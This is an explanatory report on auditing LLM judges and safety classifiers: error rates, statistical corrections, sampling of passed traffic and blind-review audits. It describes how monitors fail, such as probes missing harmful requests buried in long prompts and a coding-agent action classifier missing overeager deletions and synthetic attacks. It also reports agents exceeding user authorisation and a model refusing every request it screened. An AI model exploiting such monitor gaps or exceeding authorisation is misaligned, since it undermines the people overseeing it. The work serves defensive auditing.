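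Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of errors. On questions where nearly all configurations agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all wrong rejections, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all wrong acceptances. (Another Gemini model wrote the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been biased towards answers from its own model family.) The mix of errors also depended on the prompt. Wrong acceptances made up 81.3% of all errors with a minimal prompt, but 52.4% with detailed instructions and examples. Accuracy barely changed, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed that the new prompt made its judge stricter.

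### Judges that reject correct work

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is the clearest evidence that LLM judges are not always too agreeable. Every model caught at least 94% of the faulty restaurant recommendations in every condition, even when the accompanying account included a false claim that the broken criterion had been checked. The judges named the right criterion in 98% of their correct rejections, so they weren't rejecting at random.

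As described earlier, more elaborate accounts raised the false-alarm rate instead. The table shows the three models most affected. In the last column, each customer review had a label identifying the restaurant it described.

| | No account | Most elaborate account | Most elaborate account, labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
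| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The two Claude Opus models tested changed less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. With the most elaborate account and unlabelled reviews, Qwen's discrimination was at most 0.04. It rejected good and bad recommendations almost equally often, so its rejections were almost no evidence that a recommendation was bad.

Part of the problem was how the reviews were displayed. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons judges gave for rejecting correct work were that they could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding labels eliminated this reason. About half of the remaining wrong rejections came from judges treating a criterion as broken because no review confirmed it. The models' stated reasons may not reflect what caused their verdicts, but the drop in false alarms after labels were added does not depend on those reasons.

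Qwen's stated confidence would not have helped anyone find its mistakes, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was about 16 points lower when it made the same kind of mistake.

At the five models' average rates with unlabelled reviews, adding a detailed account to 500 faulty and 500 correct recommendations would lead to seven more faulty ones being caught and 105 more correct ones being rejected. The stricter behaviour is therefore worth having only if missing a faulty recommendation is at least fifteen times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

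### Tampered research designs

The faults in the restaurant test were easy to verify once the judge had found the right review. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, used faults that require more judgment. They took experiments from published machine-learning papers, wrote each one up as a proposal of about 1,000 words, and made a copy of each proposal with a single methodological flaw. One type of flaw lets a method use test data that it should never have access to. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text, and the final set had 1,858 pairs.

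The judge saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one. It got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would earn credit on 25% of pairs. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, earned it on 78–79%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of individual comparisons, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. An auditor who showed it each pair in only one order would have missed how often its choice depended on the order.

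Comparing two versions side by side is easier than a checker's usual job, which is to judge one item without a sound copy to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also had the judges score each proposal alone, from 0 to 100. Opus 5 was again the best, but it scored the original higher than the flawed copy in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A real gate would probably do worse, because it has to apply the same pass mark to every proposal, and scores also vary between proposals for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

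Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the test. After graduate-level reviewers examined a sample of 210 pairs, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of the whole set is valid. Among sampled pairs that three leading models had all failed, only 66% were valid. The set also excludes pairs that a group of models had found easy, so the scores understate how well judges would do on a random selection of such flaws. On the other hand, real proposals can have several flaws at once, with no indication of where to look.

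### When judges catch faults

Judges do best when they can compare the item with something reliable. In the trivia test by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo had the correct answers to compare against. Their estimates of how often it judged correctly, and how often it said "correct" otherwise, imply a catch rate of about 91% with a false-alarm rate of 4%. The judges of student feedback did far worse a year later, when the only correction they had came from the model they were judging. The two tasks also differ in other ways, but the newer exam-question test and the restaurant test also suggest that a reliable reference helps.

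In *OSReward*, the judges had screenshots of what the agent had done, but their verdicts depended much more on the agent's own description, so they were especially likely to miss a failed run that ended with a claim of success. An auditor should include such runs in the test set, with the false claim left in.

Incomplete answers are harder for an LLM judge to catch than wrong ones, even with a list of correct answers, because the judge may fill in what is missing. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B rejected 97–98% of trivia answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% and 23%, respectively, of those that were too vague. For example, an answer to a question about the five Tudor monarchs should have failed if it gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers.

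In other cases the judge identifies a fault and approves the item anyway. In the tampered-research test, judges that chose the flawed design often mentioned the flaw but dismissed it as standard practice or accepted the proposal's own justification for it. When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. It was evidently able to identify the flaw but did not use that ability consistently.

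Judges did better on the harder pairs when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. More reasoning also raised scores on this test, but it made no difference when Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges compared an answer with a verified one. Extra reasoning probably helps a judge work out whether a detail matters, but not check whether two answers match.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors, where a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess quality, from biases, where something irrelevant sways it. An auditor needs to test for these separately, using pairs of items that differ by one fault to test for errors and presenting the same items in a different order to test for one kind of bias.

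A judge may also recognise that an item is a test. Ebadian and colleagues quote one judge that wrongly claimed to remember the original paper. Judges did better once they knew a flaw was present, so a judge that suspects a test may well check more carefully than it does in ordinary work.

### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

Organisations often use an LLM judge to estimate how much of a system's output is bad. The judge's rejection rate is a poor estimate because it leaves out the bad items the judge missed and includes the good ones it wrongly rejected. An auditor who has measured both error rates can correct the estimate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for disease screening in 1978.

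The earlier formula for the approval rate, with b as the bad-item rate, can be rearranged as

rejection rate = false-alarm rate + b × (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

and solving for b gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

b = (rejection rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same steps to LLM judges. The estimator divides by the judge's discrimination, so the estimate becomes less stable as discrimination falls.

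The table compares two judges that each reject 10% of a new batch. The weak judge has the rates from the agreeableness example. The strong judge's rates come from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where a model identified 61 of 70 similar pairs of peer-review comments and wrongly labeled 3 of 94 other pairs as similar.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 25% | 87% |
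| False-alarm rate | 4% | 3% |
| Discrimination | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Estimated bad-item rate | 29% | 8% |
| Estimate if the false-alarm rate is really 2 points lower | 35% | 10% |
| Estimate if it is really 2 points higher | 21% | 6% |

For the weak judge, the correction nearly triples the raw figure of 10%, and a small error in the measured false-alarm rate changes the corrected figure by several percentage points. Such an error is quite likely unless the auditor has tested several hundred good items.

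As discrimination approaches zero, the same small errors change the estimate more and more. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the estimate grows with one over the square of the discrimination, so if discrimination halves, the auditor needs about four times as much data for the same precision. At exactly zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

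The formula can also give impossible answers. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative whenever the rejection rate is below the false-alarm rate. If the weak judge rejected only 3% of a batch, the estimated bad-item rate would be about −5%. The food-ordering gate that Zhang and colleagues studied rejected none of 100 conversations in which people had confirmed 23 defects, so the corrected estimate would be zero or negative.

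Fiedler gives a case where correcting the count made a comparison worse. Mistral Large judged answers to biology exam questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's discrimination was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, with an interval that included zero. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but in the judge's raw verdicts it appeared 12.7 points less accurate. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, it appeared 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

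The correction failed because it assumed the judge was equally accurate on both models. When Fiedler measured the judge's error rates separately for each model, the result was no longer misleadingly confident, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different method, which relies more on the hand-labelled answers when the judge is weak, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as about 15 points.

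The assumption of stable error rates can hold well enough to be useful. Jain and colleagues fitted an equation of the same kind to all 14 judges at once. They calibrated it on labelled feedback from five models, and its estimate of the share of valid feedback from a sixth was off by at most 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. That took thousands of expert labels, though, and all the feedback concerned the same student programs.

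Anyone who reports a corrected bad-item rate should therefore also report the judge's catch rate, false-alarm rate and discrimination, each with an interval and measured on output from the system in question. If the interval for discrimination includes zero, the judge's verdicts can't be used to estimate the bad-item rate, and the organisation will have to label a random sample by hand.

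## Finding what a safety classifier lets through

A busy safety classifier may judge a million items a week, and people rarely look at the ones it passes. An auditor can test it with planted items and matched pairs, as with an LLM judge, but these tests cover only the kinds of fault the auditor thought to include. To find other kinds, the auditor has to search the passed traffic, where perhaps one item in ten thousand is harmful.

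### From a score to a block

Most classifiers score each item, and the surrounding program blocks any item that scores above a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built such classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each one is a probe, a small model that reads the internal activity of Gemini, Google's language model, while Gemini processes a prompt. Probes need very little extra computation because Gemini computes that activity anyway.

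The choice of threshold depends on which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a set of labelled prompts. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare and the team wanted ordinary users to almost never be blocked.

Some systems use two thresholds, passing items that score low, blocking items that score high, and sending the rest to a slower, more capable model. When the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. A harmful prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes without reaching the second model.

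### How a classifier can fail quietly

The simplest cause of missed harmful items is a raised threshold. Suppose a classifier has a d′ of 3 and a threshold midway between the average scores of harmless and harmful items, so it catches 93% of harmful items and wrongly blocks 7% of harmless ones. After users complain, an engineer raises the threshold until the classifier wrongly blocks only about 0.1% of harmless items. The catch rate drops to about 50%, but the complaints stop and no error message appears.

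A new kind of traffic can have the same effect even if no one changes the settings. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request appeared beside or between large amounts of ordinary code.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
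| Averages its score over the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Takes the highest score in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Adds up the highest scores from 20 detectors | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The first probe catches 86% of short attacks, but its approvals are vacuous on long prompts, where it flags 0.9% of attacks and 0.5% of ordinary requests. It averages over the whole prompt, so a few harmful lines in that much code barely change the result. The fourth probe catches every long attack but also blocks four in five ordinary long prompts, which would make it unusable. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks it missed to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much.

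Guard models, language models trained to screen prompts and replies, can also do badly on unfamiliar data. Young (2025) tested ten of them in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The best model overall classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones, while another model's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects some models had seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, and 135 of the 145 were harmful, so any lenient model would have scored badly on them. Young also cites studies in which guard models did worse in languages other than English.

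The format of a case also matters. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that a guard model able to classify prompts and replies did not naturally represent the same case similarly in another format, such as a record of an agent's actions. Training the model on matched versions of each case in different formats helped.

An update to the model that supplies a classifier's input can also make the classifier fail. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update. The chance that the classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a monitor that tracked confidence might have missed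 the failure.

Real updates may do much less damage than the noise Sahoo and colleagues added to embeddings. They used small models and caution that their noise may not resemble an actual update. They say the noise turns each embedding by about one degree, but random noise of the stated size in each of roughly 900 coordinates would turn an embedding by about 30 degrees. Their advice to retest a classifier on labelled items after every model update is sensible either way.

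### Why blocks say little about misses

When harmful items are rare, the block rate and the approval rate both barely change if a classifier loses its ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones. If one item in 10,000 is harmful and the false-alarm rate stays fixed, losing that ability entirely would lower the block rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Checking whether a classifier's blocks were correct doesn't reveal what it missed either. Meta's *Precision* defines precision as the share of content Meta acted against that broke its rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. A system that removed one blatant post and missed a million others would score 100%. Facebook (2021) conceded a similar limitation in another popular figure, the share of removed hate speech that its systems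 had found before any user reported it. That share had risen from 23.6% to more than 97%, but it excludes hate speech that nobody found.

### Sampling the passed items

Suppose a classifier passes 1,000,000 items in a week, 100 of them harmful, and the auditor can have people label 3,000. A random sample of that size contains 0.3 harmful items on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. By the rule of three, a sample with no harmful items is compatible with a harmful share of up to 0.1%, or 1,000 items. The auditor would have to label about 30,000 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful item.

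The classifier's scores can make the search more efficient, because harmful items that pass often score just under the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 100 harmful items are among the 10,000 highest-scoring items that passed. The auditor labels equal numbers from that group and from the rest of the passed items.

| | Just under the threshold | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Passed items | 10,000 | 990,000 |
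| Harmful items (unknown to the auditor) | 60 | 40 |
| Items labelled | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Harmful items found, on average | 9 | 0.06 |
| Passed items that each labelled item represents | 6.7 | 660 |
| Estimated harmful items, on average | 60 | 40 |

Nine harmful items in 3,000 would suggest 3,000 in the whole million, 30 times too many, because the auditor deliberately looked where harmful items were common. Weighting corrects for this:

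estimated harmful items = sum over groups of (group size ÷ items labelled) × harmful items found

The weighted estimate is right on average but will rarely be right in any one week. About 94% of the time, the sample from the large group contains no harmful items and the estimate is about 60. Otherwise, the sample usually contains one harmful item, which counts as 660 and raises the estimate to about 720.

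It is therefore better to report the groups separately. Nine harmful items in a sample of 1,500 give a 95% interval of about 32 to 114 harmful items in the group just under the threshold. Finding none in the other 1,500 means there could still be nearly 2,000 among the remaining 990,000, so this design gives a weaker upper limit on the total than the plain random sample did. But the auditor now has nine real misses to study, when the plain random sample would probably have found none.

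Calculating the catch rate also requires the number of harmful items the classifier blocked. If it blocked 500 items and a labelled sample shows that 80% of them were harmful, it caught about 400 harmful items. If it missed another 100, its catch rate is 80%. An auditor who estimated 60 misses would calculate 87%, and one who estimated 720 would calculate 36%.

Labelling errors can badly distort the weighted total. Wrongly marking one harmless item in 1,000 as harmful would raise the total by about 1,000, ten times the real number of harmful items, while overlooking a tenth of the harmful items would lower it by only a tenth. A second person should therefore check every item marked harmful before the auditor applies the weights.

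### When the score itself is wrong

Sampling by score works only if harmful items tend to score higher than harmless ones. The probe that averaged over whole prompts would have given most long attacks ordinary scores, leaving them in the large group, where labeling 1,500 items is unlikely to uncover any harmful ones.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest samples content to find policy violations. Every day, Pinterest draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by its risk score, plus a small constant so that low-scoring items can still be selected. Across three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per labelled item as sampling by views alone.

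In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues then made the risk score much less accurate. The weighted estimate stayed correct on average, but the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, and the 95% interval became 63% wider. Raising the score to the fourth power before sampling made the sample depend too heavily on it. The interval was then 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

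Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of selection, so an auditor who saves effort by labeling only the items just under the threshold learns nothing about the rest. It also helps to group passed items by something other than the score, such as length, language, format or the verdict of a second, differently built classifier. A few hundred labels reserved for very long prompts would have a far better chance of revealing what the averaging probe misses if attacks were common among those prompts, but the auditor would first have to suspect that length matters.

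### What the platforms publish

Large social platforms have run this kind of audit for years. Meta's *Prevalence* describes how the company samples views of content on Facebook and Instagram, has people label what each view showed, and estimates the share of all views that were of violating content. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them. If it can't estimate the share because a type of violation is too rare, it publishes only an upper limit.

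In the second quarter of 2026, Meta estimated that 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views were of adult nudity or sexual activity that broke its rules, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Over the same period, views of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Estimating the nudity figure this precisely with simple random sampling would take at least several hundred thousand labels.

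YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. YouTube (2021) first published it as 0.16–0.18% of views, more than 70% below the rate for the same quarter of 2017. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that the measure excludes spam and depends on reviewers' verdicts on a sample of views.

These figures can change even when the amount of harmful content does not. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views because changes to reviewers' training and workflows affected how they labelled the samples. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in early 2025.

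A prevalence figure that stays the same can be just as hard to interpret. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* points out that Facebook removed 79% less hate speech after Meta largely stopped removing it automatically in January 2025, yet the reported prevalence hardly changed. The institute concludes that either Meta had been removing posts that nobody would have seen or its measure is missing something. The first is quite possible, since removals are counted in posts and prevalence in views. YouTube said in 2021 that it removed 75% of violating content before it reached ten views. A platform that narrows its rules will also record fewer violations, whatever its users see. The published numbers do not show which of these explains the steady prevalence.

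The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but it does not specify whether they must estimate what the automation missed.

Counting views makes sense for a social platform, where harm grows with the audience. It suits coding agents less well, because a single approved command can delete a database.

### Claude Code's action classifier

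The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no on each action it receives, with instructions to block if in doubt. The second examines only the actions that the first flagged, and reasons before it decides. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action.

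It published these error rates in 2026:

| | False alarms on real traffic (10,000 actions) | Misses on real overeager actions (52) | Misses on synthetic attacks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that exceeds what the user authorised, such as deleting shared branches of a codebase when asked to tidy up old ones. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more overeager actions. It distinguishes overeager actions from acceptable ones better (d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6) and also raises the threshold for flagging an action (c rises from about −0.1 to 0.8). Catch rate minus false-alarm rate falls slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83, because it weights the two rates equally.

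The 17% corresponds to about 9 misses in 52, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.)

The 52 cases are few, and Anthropic found them only in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had mistaken something the user said earlier for permission. An auditor who chose which passed actions to review by how dangerous they looked might therefore find many of these misses, even if the final score was low.

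Anthropic also looked for harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that another safety system had already flagged. It reports that 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval. A model did the grading. Without a sample of the unflagged sessions, nobody can use the 2.4% to estimate the rate across all of Claude Code's traffic.

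### Synthetic attacks and real mistakes

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a retest with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo shared some successful synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on those attacks and on others Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had worked from.

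Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, which could make them harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. But synthetic cases can also be easier to catch. In the earlier results, the same classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attacks and 17% of real overeager actions, a difference too large for the small sample to explain. An attack may be plainly outside the user's request, whereas judging an overeager action often depends on what the user meant by a vague instruction, so a lower miss rate on one is weak evidence about the other.

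Independent tests have found the worst results with vague instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because many were file edits that never reached the classifier. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later used the same tasks to test newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones, so its block rate was only 9 percentage points higher for unauthorised actions. None of the three checkers rejected unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

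Most of these errors resulted from missing rules rather than flaws in the classifiers. In 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that was not in the user's request or in anything the agent had read, such as "only delete files that belong to you". Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again.

| | Catch rate without rules | False-alarm rate without rules | Catch rate with rules | False-alarm rate with rules |
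|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 42% | 92% | 2% |
| Codex | 8% | 10% | 74–80% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 29% | 80% | 2% |

The rules came from the test's answer key, so few real users would state them as completely. The samples are also small and the verdicts unstable. Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions when given identical requests on three occasions. Still, approvals that were close to vacuous became informative once the checker's input included what the user had allowed.

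When Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind Claude Code's classifier with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. An auditor who sampled only the passed actions would have seen the drop in misses but not the rise in wrong blocks.

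## Comparing blind reviewers

A labelled sample of a classifier's passes is only as reliable as its labels. A disagreement audit tests the people or models who do the labelling by having a second reviewer judge the same items without knowing the first verdict. An adjudicator then settles the differences. Unlike planted items, the audit can reveal faults that nobody expected.

### Running a disagreement audit

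The auditor draws one random sample from the approved items and another from the rejected ones, shuffles them together, and removes anything that reveals the first verdict, such as comments or later revisions. If the auditor used only approved items, the second reviewer would know the first verdict, and the auditor would learn nothing about false alarms or about how many known-bad items the second reviewer overlooks.

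The adjudicator then decides every item on which the reviewers disagree, without knowing who gave which verdict. The adjudicator should also examine some items on which the reviewers agree, because two people can make the same mistake.

Suppose a reviewer approved 9,700 of last month's 10,000 code changes and rejected 300. The auditor samples 400 approvals and 100 rejections, with these invented results:

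| | 400 approvals | 100 rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer agrees | 384 | 60 |
| Verdicts differ, first reviewer was right | 6 | 10 |
| Verdicts differ, second reviewer was right | 10 | 30 |
| Bad changes, if agreed verdicts are correct | 10 | 70 |

The first reviewer caught an estimated 46% of the bad changes, although only 2.5% of her approvals were wrong. She approved about 243 bad changes (2.5% of 9,700) and correctly rejected 210 (70% of 300), so she caught 210 of about 453. She also rejected about 90 good changes, a false-alarm rate of just under 1%. Because the estimated catch rate rests on ten wrong approvals, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 61%.

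The two reviewers would have agreed on about 95% of changes across the whole month. The auditor can't tell from that rate who was right when they disagreed, and so needs the adjudicator's decisions. Here the second reviewer was right in 40 of the 56 disagreements.

### What re-reading cervical smears finds

American laboratories have for decades run a limited version of this audit on cervical smears, or Pap smears, which are slides of cells that a technician searches for signs of cancer or its precursors. *New Tests for Cervical Cancer Screening* reports that US rules require laboratories to manually re-screen 10% of the smears they read as normal. According to the reference site PathologyOutlines, a qualified technician usually re-reads at least 10% of each colleague's negative smears before the laboratory releases the results, and sends anything abnormal to a pathologist. The New York State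 Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) also requires the selection to be random and to include patients at higher risk.

Re-screening Pap smears that were called normal catches very little. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed a clinical trial with 25,124 slides. Routine re-screeners missed 73% of the abnormal smears, more than three times the miss rate of the first screeners, and lowered the laboratory's overall miss rate by less than 1%. The abnormal smears left for them are probably harder to spot, since the first screener missed them. Abnormal smears are also rarer among those called normal, and the re-screener knows that each one has already been passed.

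A second reader who misses many errors makes the first reader look more accurate than she is. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes a standard calculation that estimates a screener's misses by re-screening a sample of her negatives and scaling up the number of abnormal smears found. Suppose 375 of 10,000 smears are abnormal and the first screener catches 300 of them, or 80%, with no false alarms. A 10% sample of her negatives will contain seven or eight of the 75 she missed. A re-screener who overlooks 73% of those will find about two. Scaling up gives an estimate of 20 misses and a catch rate of 94%, compared with the true 75 misses and 80%.

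Real laboratories show a similar gap. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), most laboratories that rely on re-screening report catch rates well above 95%, while large blinded studies find around 80%. A pile of negatives contains no known abnormal smears, so the laboratory can't measure what the re-screener misses. *Technological advances*, a history of the Welsh screening programme, mentions at least two laboratories that slipped known positive slides into the pile.

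The laboratory that Renshaw, Brimo and Auger studied in Montreal solved the problem by doing the extra reading first. One technician looked at each of 51,792 smears for about a minute, and a different technician then read it in full without knowing the quick verdict. A pathologist settled every case that either technician flagged. The quick readers saw abnormal smears as well as normal ones, so the laboratory could measure how many abnormal smears they caught and correct for the ones they missed. The corrected catch rate of the full reading was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight, and individual technicians ranged from 64% to 100%.

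A log of rejections would have been an unreliable substitute. In the first eight months, technicians who flagged more smears also tended to catch more of the abnormal ones (a correlation of 0.83). In the next eight months, the correlation was only 0.28.

Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, compared three ways of finding missed cases, using 6,135 smears. The 10% random review found seven, a review of higher-risk patients found 32, and a quick look at every smear before the full reading found 132. The quick look took only twice as long as the 10% review.

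Most of that advantage comes from covering every smear. *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* (Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues, 2008) reports that a one-minute look at all 3,067 negatives in a Brazilian laboratory found 77 abnormal smears. Two experienced readers who re-examined only 370 of the negatives found 22, more than twice as many per smear. A quick second look at everything may be better for catching as many faults as possible, but measuring the miss rate requires a careful look at a sample.

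The share of approvals that a second reader overturns is also easy to mistake for the miss rate. CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* notes that some published "false negative rates" were the share of negative smears that looked abnormal on review. In one study it lists, reviewers overturned 2.0% of 19,474 negative smears, although the laboratories had missed 30% of the abnormal smears.

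### Agreement by chance

Two reviewers can agree on most items without reading any of them. If each approves 97% of items at random, both approve an item with probability 0.97 × 0.97 and both reject it with probability 0.03 × 0.03, so they agree about 94% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

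Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each kept its approval rate but their verdicts were unrelated. For the two random reviewers, observed and chance agreement are both 94%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when bad items are rare. In the table, two reviewers each catch 80% of bad items and wrongly reject 1.4% of good ones, and their errors are independent. Only the share of bad items changes.

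| Bad items | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.6% | 51.7% | 0.64 |
| 2% | 96.6% | 94.2% | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 0.04 |

In the last row, each reviewer rejects about 15 items in 1,000. Nearly all of these are false alarms, and the two reviewers raise them on different items, so kappa is close to zero even though each reviewer would catch four out of five bad items. A low kappa on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't prove that approvals are vacuous.

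An audit of Polish smears shows the same effect in real data. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, had three pathologists, each with about 30 years of experience, re-read two groups of smears mixed together. The first group was 374 smears reported as normal in women who were diagnosed with cervical cancer within 42 months. The second was 866 control smears. Two of the pathologists agreed on 64% of the first group and 62% of the controls, but their kappas were 0.39 and 0.25. The kappas differ mostly because the mix of verdicts made chance agreement higher on the controls, at about 49% compared with 42%.

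A high kappa can also mislead. If two reviewers reject every command containing "delete" and approve everything else, their kappa is 1 whether or not the deletions are harmful. An auditor should publish the four counts behind kappa (both approve, both reject, and the two kinds of disagreement) along with the adjudicator's decisions.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

Two reviewers' findings can also be used to estimate how many faults both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

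Suppose the first reviewer finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same. The second reviewer found m of the first reviewer's n₁ faults, a share of m ÷ n₁. If the two work independently and all faults are equally easy to find, the second reviewer should have found the same share of all N faults, so n₂ ÷ N = m ÷ n₁. Rearranging gives

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

In the code-change example, the second reviewer rejected 60 of the 70 bad changes in the sample of rejections, or 86%. If she also caught 86% of the bad changes among the approvals, then the approvals contained about 283 bad changes, including the 243 she exposed. Adding the 210 that the first reviewer caught gives 493 bad changes instead of 453, and the first reviewer's catch rate drops from 46% to 43%. This is the same calculation as the formula, with n₁ = 210, n₂ = 423 and m = 180.

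Anthropic's planted-command experiment can be used to check the method, because the true number of dangerous commands is known to be 1,053. The testers caught 143, the classifier caught 937, and 137 were caught by both, so the formula gives 143 × 937 ÷ 137 = 978.

The 7% error matters because the method is meant to estimate how many commands both checkers missed. Together they stopped 943 commands, so the formula implies that 35 got past both. The real number was 110, more than three times as many.

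The estimate was too low because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have shared about 127 catches instead of 137. A larger overlap raises m and lowers N. In the extreme case, neither reviewer can detect some faults, perhaps because neither can see what a script does when it runs, and the formula leaves those faults out.

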